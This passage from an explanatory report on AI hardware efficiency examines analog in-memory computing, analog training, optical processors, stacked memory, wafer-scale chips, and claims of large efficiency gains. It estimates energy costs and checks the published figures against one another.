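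Reducing the energy used for multiplication wouldn't help much on its own. Arithmetic takes an estimated 21% to 54% of an H100's power, so a chip that used no power for arithmetic but otherwise worked like an H100 would be only 1.3 to 2.2 times as efficient. Any larger gain would also require moving less data.

### Multiplying with a grid of resistors

Analog in-memory computing tries to save both. It uses a grid of wires with a resistor at every crossing, and each resistor stores one weight as its conductance (how easily it lets current through). The chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages. By Ohm's law, each resistor passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage, and by Kirchhoff's law the currents in a column add up:

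column current = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …

For example, 0.1 volts across a 50-microsiemens resistor and 0.2 volts across a 20-microsiemens resistor give currents of 5 and 4 microamperes, which add up to 9. A 256×256 grid does 65,536 multiply-adds at once this way, without fetching any weights. Conductances can't be negative, so most designs use two resistors per weight and subtract one current from the other.

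The rest of the model is digital, so the chip has to convert every input to a voltage and every column current back to a number. The converters for the output can take up to 60% of the energy in recent chips, as Kavishwar and Shanbhag (2025), in *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing*, show. *Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures* (2023) estimates the energy of one conversion with b bits as

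(100 femtojoules × b + 1 attojoule × 4ᵇ) × V²

A femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule, and an attojoule is a millionth. The second term grows quickly because each extra bit requires halving the noise, which takes four times the energy. The table uses a supply of 1 volt.

| Bits | Energy per conversion (pJ) | Energy per multiply-add with 256 rows (pJ) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.003 |
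| 10 | 2.0 | 0.008 |
| 13 | 68 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 4,300 | 17 |

Each extra bit adds little energy up to about 10 bits but nearly quadruples the energy beyond that, and exact sums soon need more than 10. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) gives the example of 5-bit weights in 256 rows, which can produce 32 × 256 = 8,192 different sums and so need 13 bits. BF16 numbers have 8 significant bits, so an exact sum of 256 products of two such numbers would need 24 bits, even if all the exponents were equal. By the formula, that would take about a microjoule per multiply-add, over a million times as much energy as digital arithmetic.

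Splitting the numbers into single bits avoids this. With one weight bit per column and one input bit at a time, a column's sum is at most 256, which an 8-bit converter can measure almost exactly. But 8-bit weights and inputs then need 8 × 8 = 64 conversions, which use about 0.22 pJ per multiply-add. A digital 8-bit multiply-add uses about 0.12 pJ, based on Horowitz's figures adjusted to 7 nm. So an analog chip that gets the same answer as a digital one saves no energy on arithmetic, although it still avoids moving the weights.

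Most designs accept some rounding instead. *Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design* (2024) compares four versions of an accelerator, ranging from one that adds 128 values and reads the sum with 6 bits to one that adds 8,192 values and reads the sum with 9 bits. The two versions in between used the least energy on an image-recognition network. Adding more values at once reduces the number of conversions, but it requires longer columns, which small layers can't fill. Larger grids also lose more voltage along their wires.

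### What counts as the same precision?

A digital unit gives the same answer every time, but an analog one gives a slightly different answer each time, so the number of bits in its converters says little about its precision. Kavishwar and Shanbhag recommend measuring

compute signal-to-noise ratio = variance of the correct results / variance of the errors

The errors include circuit noise as well as rounding, and each extra bit of accuracy quadruples the ratio. Rounding a result to BF16 gives a ratio of roughly 400,000, so an analog unit would need about the same ratio to be comparably accurate. Even then, its circuit noise could be larger than a small result, because the noise stays the same size while BF16 rounding error shrinks with the number.

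In a model of a 28 nm circuit, Kavishwar and Shanbhag chose the converter's range to maximise this ratio, which let the converter use three fewer bits for sums of 256 one-bit products. By the formula above, going from 8 bits to 5 would save about 40% of the conversion energy. For training, the ratio is only a proxy, and a better test is whether a model reaches the same loss with the same amount of computation.

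### Why training is harder

Training needs three matrix products for each weight matrix. The grid performs the forward product as described, and it can also perform the backward product if the chip applies voltages to the columns and reads currents from the rows. The third product, the weight gradient, doesn't use the stored weights, so the grid can't compute it in the same way.

*Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weight gradient to digital hardware because small errors can ruin it. Contributions from different tokens largely cancel, so if one is +10.0 and another is −9.9, a small error in either can wipe out the remaining 0.1. In a test on a small text model, rounding the gradients to 8 bits badly damaged training, while rounding the weights or activations hardly mattered. The test probably exaggerates the problem, since large 8-bit runs like DeepSeek-V3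 use scaling factors and more precise sums. But the weight gradient is a third of the arithmetic in the matrix products, so if it stays digital, analog hardware can cut their energy at most threefold, even if the other two thirds used no energy.

The resistors also have to change at every training step. Falcone, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator*, tested devices that IBM built on top of a 130 nm chip. Setting one to within 2% of its target took 11 voltage pulses on average, and getting within 0.2% took 89. Neighbouring BF16 values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart. Over the roughly 975,000 steps used to train Llama 3.1 405B, each device would need 11 million pulses at 11 per step, or 87 million at 89 per step. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) gives the lifetime of such devices as about a million to a billion cycles, so a single run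 could wear out many of them.

In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) used weaker, single pulses of less than one volt and didn't check the result. This took 460 times less energy than the usual method, and four devices still worked after 1.5 million pulses. Wu and colleagues use fewer pulses by adding up small updates in digital memory until they are large enough to write to the device. That reduces wear, but the chip then needs both a resistor and a stored digital number for every weight.

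Drift may matter less in training than in inference. Falcone and colleagues could set their devices to 35 distinct levels, but after ten minutes neighbouring levels overlapped by about 10%. Meta's training steps took about seven seconds on average, so new updates would arrive long before the levels drifted that far. The energy needed to write updated weights would also be a small problem in a run like Meta's, because each copy of the model processed about 130,000 tokens between updates.

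### The largest models trained on real devices

The largest model trained with all its weight matrices on physical analog devices has 205,000 weights, according to a survey by Wu and colleagues. It was trained in 2018 to classify images, and Llama 3.1 405B is about two million times as large. The survey includes models for which a computer calculated the gradients or controlled the pulses.

| Experiment | What was real | Size | Result |
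|---|---|---|---|
| Renaudineau and colleagues, one layer | Devices and sums, with gradients in software | 32×64 grid | 69.5% accuracy on four species of bear |
| Renaudineau and colleagues, two layers | Devices, with sums in software | Up to 8,064 devices | 89.5–90.0% on the same task |
| Falcone and colleagues | 32 devices, used to calibrate a simulation | 235,000 weights | 96.9% on handwritten digits, compared with 98.3% digitally |
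| Wu and colleagues | Device measurements, used to calibrate a simulation | 123.5 million weights | Higher loss than digital training at every size |

*Forward-only learning in memristor arrays* describes a hardware experiment that trained only the last layers of an image classifier, on features from a digitally pretrained network. *Analog Alchemy* (2024) describes another, in which a computer controlled the training of a recurrent network with all its weights on a 14 nm chip.

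Wu and colleagues simulated much larger models, and their results allow a rough estimate of how much extra computation is needed to offset analog errors. In the largest of three direct comparisons, analog training reached a loss of 4.87 and digital training reached 4.55. They found that loss falls with about the 0.23 power of model size, so an analog model would have to be about 1.33 times as large to match the digital model's loss. Training it on proportionally more data would take about 1.8 times as much computation. This reduces the maximum energy saving in the matrix products from threefold to about 1.7-fold.

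The simulation assumes 16-bit converters for the inputs and 9-bit converters for the outputs but leaves out their energy, area and delay, so the real saving could easily be negative. Wu and colleagues say they have shown that the approach is feasible, not that it is more efficient.

### Computing with light

An optical processor represents its inputs as beams of light. Modulators set the strength of each beam, optical components weaken or combine the beams according to the weights, and detectors add up the light that arrives. Multiplying a vector by an n×n matrix takes n² multiply-adds but only n modulators and n detectors, so

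energy per multiply-add = (laser + modulator + detector + converters, per number) / n

Doubling the width of the matrix therefore halves the energy per multiply-add, whereas in a digital chip the arithmetic takes the same energy per operation at any width.

The light can take very little energy. Photons arrive at random, so a detector that counts N of them has a signal-to-noise ratio of about N. Matching BF16 rounding takes at least 400,000 photons per result, which together carry about 0.05 pJ at the infrared wavelengths used in telecommunications. In a matrix 128 wide, that is 0.0004 pJ per multiply-add. Even if inefficient lasers and optical losses raised it a hundredfold, it would be only 0.04 pJ. A 10-bit converter adds about 2 pJ per result, and converters fast enough for optical hardware usually take more.

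Lightmatter described the best-documented optical processor in *Nature* in April 2025. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for an H100 at its BF16 peak. Its 16-bit format isn't quite BF16, because the numbers in each block share a scale. The processor ran finished models for image recognition, language and Atari games, but didn't train them. Lightelligence described a processor in the same month that had a 64×64 optical matrix and was designed to solve optimisation problems with little delay.

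Both used small matrices, and the area taken up by the multipliers is a serious obstacle to using larger ones. A matrix 16,384 wide, the width of Llama 3.1 405B, would need 268 million optical multipliers. Even if each measured only 10 × 10 micrometres, which is optimistic, they would cover about 33 times the area of an H100. A smaller optical unit can process a large matrix block by block, but then n is the width of the block. It must also fetch weights and activations from ordinary memory, so the limit of 1.3 to 2.2 times still applies.

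Few analog or optical products have come out so far. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) lists commercial AI chips with published speed and power figures. As of summer 2025, it included three makers of analog chips and no optical processors.

### Stacked memory, whole wafers and optical links

New packaging shortens the distance data has to travel and keeps the arithmetic digital and exact. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) compares five hypothetical designs. The study covers text generation, but dividing each design's peak arithmetic rate by its bandwidth shows how much data reuse it would need in training.

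| Design | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8-bit peak (quadrillion FLOP/s) | Memory | FLOP needed per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3e beside the chip | 4 | 2.25 | 96 GB | 563 |
| HBM4 beside the chip | 18 | 2.25 | 192 GB | 125 |
| DRAM stacked on the chip | 30 | 2.25 | 36 GB | 75 |
| SRAM only | 117 | 1.13 | 512 MB | 10 |
| SRAM only, whole wafer of 25 dies | 2,250 | 28.13 | 11 GB | 13 |

Stacked DRAM would barely speed up the training of a large dense model. Llama's wide layers already allow about 3,000 FLOP per byte, more than any design in the table needs. Element-by-element operations depend on bandwidth, but they took so little time in Meta's run that memory 7.5 times as fast would have cut training time by about 2%.

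Mixture-of-experts models would benefit more. An expert in DeepSeek-V3 needs about 340 tokens at a time to keep the first design in the table busy, but only 38 with stacked DRAM. Faster memory also makes smaller pieces of work efficient. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, giving H100s 7.5 times the memory bandwidth would shorten the smallest efficient piece from 104 to 14 microseconds, and the largest efficient run would grow from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 10³⁰ FLOP. That would help laboratories use more chips in one run, but wouldn't make each chip calculate faster.

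Heat is the main difficulty. An H100 produces 0.86 watts of heat per square millimetre, and with DRAM on top, that heat has to pass through the memory, which leaks charge faster as it gets hotter. In 2025 the Belgian research centre Imec simulated stacks of HBM on a GPU and found peak temperatures of about 140 °C, compared with about 70 °C when the memory sits beside the GPU, as it usually does. Imec brought the temperature back down to about 70 °C with several changes, including halving the GPU's clock speed, which by itself made training steps 28% slower.

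A wafer-scale chip shortens the connections between dies. Manufacturers usually cut a wafer into dies and, as Epoch AI notes, join several of them in one package to get past the size limit on a single die. Cerebras instead keeps 46,225 square millimetres of the wafer in one piece. Davies and colleagues assume that combining results would take 0.8 microseconds across such a wafer and 1.5 microseconds across more than 16 separate chips. Communication takes about half of the 9 microseconds per matrix product in the latency floor, so reducing it to 0.8 microseconds would cut the minimum time for Llama's run from 74 minutes to about 44.

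The wafer doesn't escape the limits on energy, though, because each multiply-add still takes energy. Cerebras's current system draws about 23 kilowatts, as much as 33 H100s. Memory is also scarce. Each wafer holds 44 gigabytes, so Llama's weights alone would fill 19 wafers. Cerebras therefore keeps the weights outside and sends them to the wafer layer by layer. This works in practice for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, which the company trained on its wafers and published in 2023. That is far beyond anything in analog or optical computing.

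Optical links between packages mainly help with distance. Fast electrical links reach only a metre or two, which is why NVIDIA puts its groups of 72 chips in one rack. If optical links joined eight racks at the same speed, the shortest efficient piece would fall from 31 to about 4 microseconds, and latency would become the bottleneck. Optical links do little to reduce latency, because light takes only 0.1 microseconds to travel through 20 metres of fibre and most of the delay comes from switches, software and the chips themselves.

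### Can 14 nm chips rival 4 nm ones?

Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, claimed in a speech on 25 November 2025 that stacking 14 nm logic with 18 nm DRAM could give performance comparable to NVIDIA's 4 nm GPUs. If so, this would weaken the effect of US export controls, because China can make both kinds of chip itself.

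Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert* translates the speech. Wei said such chips could cut energy use by 85% and cost 57% as much as conventional designs in a computing centre with 10²¹ FLOP per second. The translation gives no single-chip speed, benchmark or product name. Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* adds that Wei mentioned 120 trillion operations per second at about 60 watts, without giving the number format.

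Some news reports made the claim sound more concrete than it was. A headline in the Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES, *China's new 3D hybrid-bonded AI chip rivals Nvidia's 4nm class*, suggests that the chip exists. TrendForce (2025) repeated a *South China Morning Post* report that compared the chip with NVIDIA's processors for AI training. But Tom's Hardware, which relied on DIGITIMES, called the idea "strictly hypothetical" and found no evidence that China could build the chip with its current technology.

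Wei's numbers come to 2 trillion operations per joule. That is 1.4 times the H100's rate if they refer to 16-bit arithmetic, but only 0.7 times if they refer to 8-bit. The B200's 16-bit rate is slightly higher, at 2.25 trillion. Tom's Hardware compares Wei's figure with 8.3 trillion for the B200, but the B200 figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, so the comparison is fair only if Wei also meant 4 bits. Whichever precision Wei meant, one chip would be much slower than a GPU. At 16 bits, it would take eight of them to match one H100.

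If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, it is hard to believe for a 14 nm process. It would leave 1 pJ for each multiply-add, including data movement, while by Horowitz's adjusted figures the arithmetic alone takes 0.77 pJ even at 7 nm. NVIDIA's V100, made at 12 nm, performs 0.42 trillion operations per joule, or about 4.8 pJ per multiply-add. Bonded memory reduces the energy for moving data, but it doesn't make a 14 nm multiplier more efficient.

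The 85% saving also depends on the baseline. If a chip that performs 2 trillion operations per joule uses 85% less energy than a conventional one, the conventional one performs only 0.3 trillion per joule, fewer than the V100 from 2017. According to Tom's Hardware, Wei compared his design's efficiency with that of Intel's Xeon CPUs, so the baseline may not have been a GPU.

The idea could still work for generating text, which depends mostly on memory bandwidth. The cache that AMD bonds to some of its processors has a bandwidth of 2.5 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware. Eight chips with that bandwidth would together provide 20 terabytes per second, six times as much as an H100. Training a large dense model would leave most of that bandwidth unused.

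### A claim of 10,000x

In October 2025, the American start-up Extropic estimated that its chip designs could match GPUs on a simple image benchmark using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. The chips use the random noise in transistors to draw samples from a probability distribution.

Extropic compared its design with conventional image generators on a GPU at generating small greyscale pictures of clothing. The comparison covered the energy used to produce pictures with a finished model, not to train one. Extropic had built and measured small test circuits, but the factor of 10,000 came from an analysis of a larger chip that it hadn't built. The design also uses a different kind of model from a transformer, so the result doesn't carry over to language models without evidence that such a model can predict text equally well.

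A 10,000-fold gain in transformer training would be much harder. It would leave 0.00014 pJ for each multiply-add. At Dally's figure of 0.1 pJ per bit per millimetre, that is enough energy to move one 16-bit number about 90 nanometres. Even if the chip used each number a thousand times after moving it, the number could travel less than a tenth of a millimetre.
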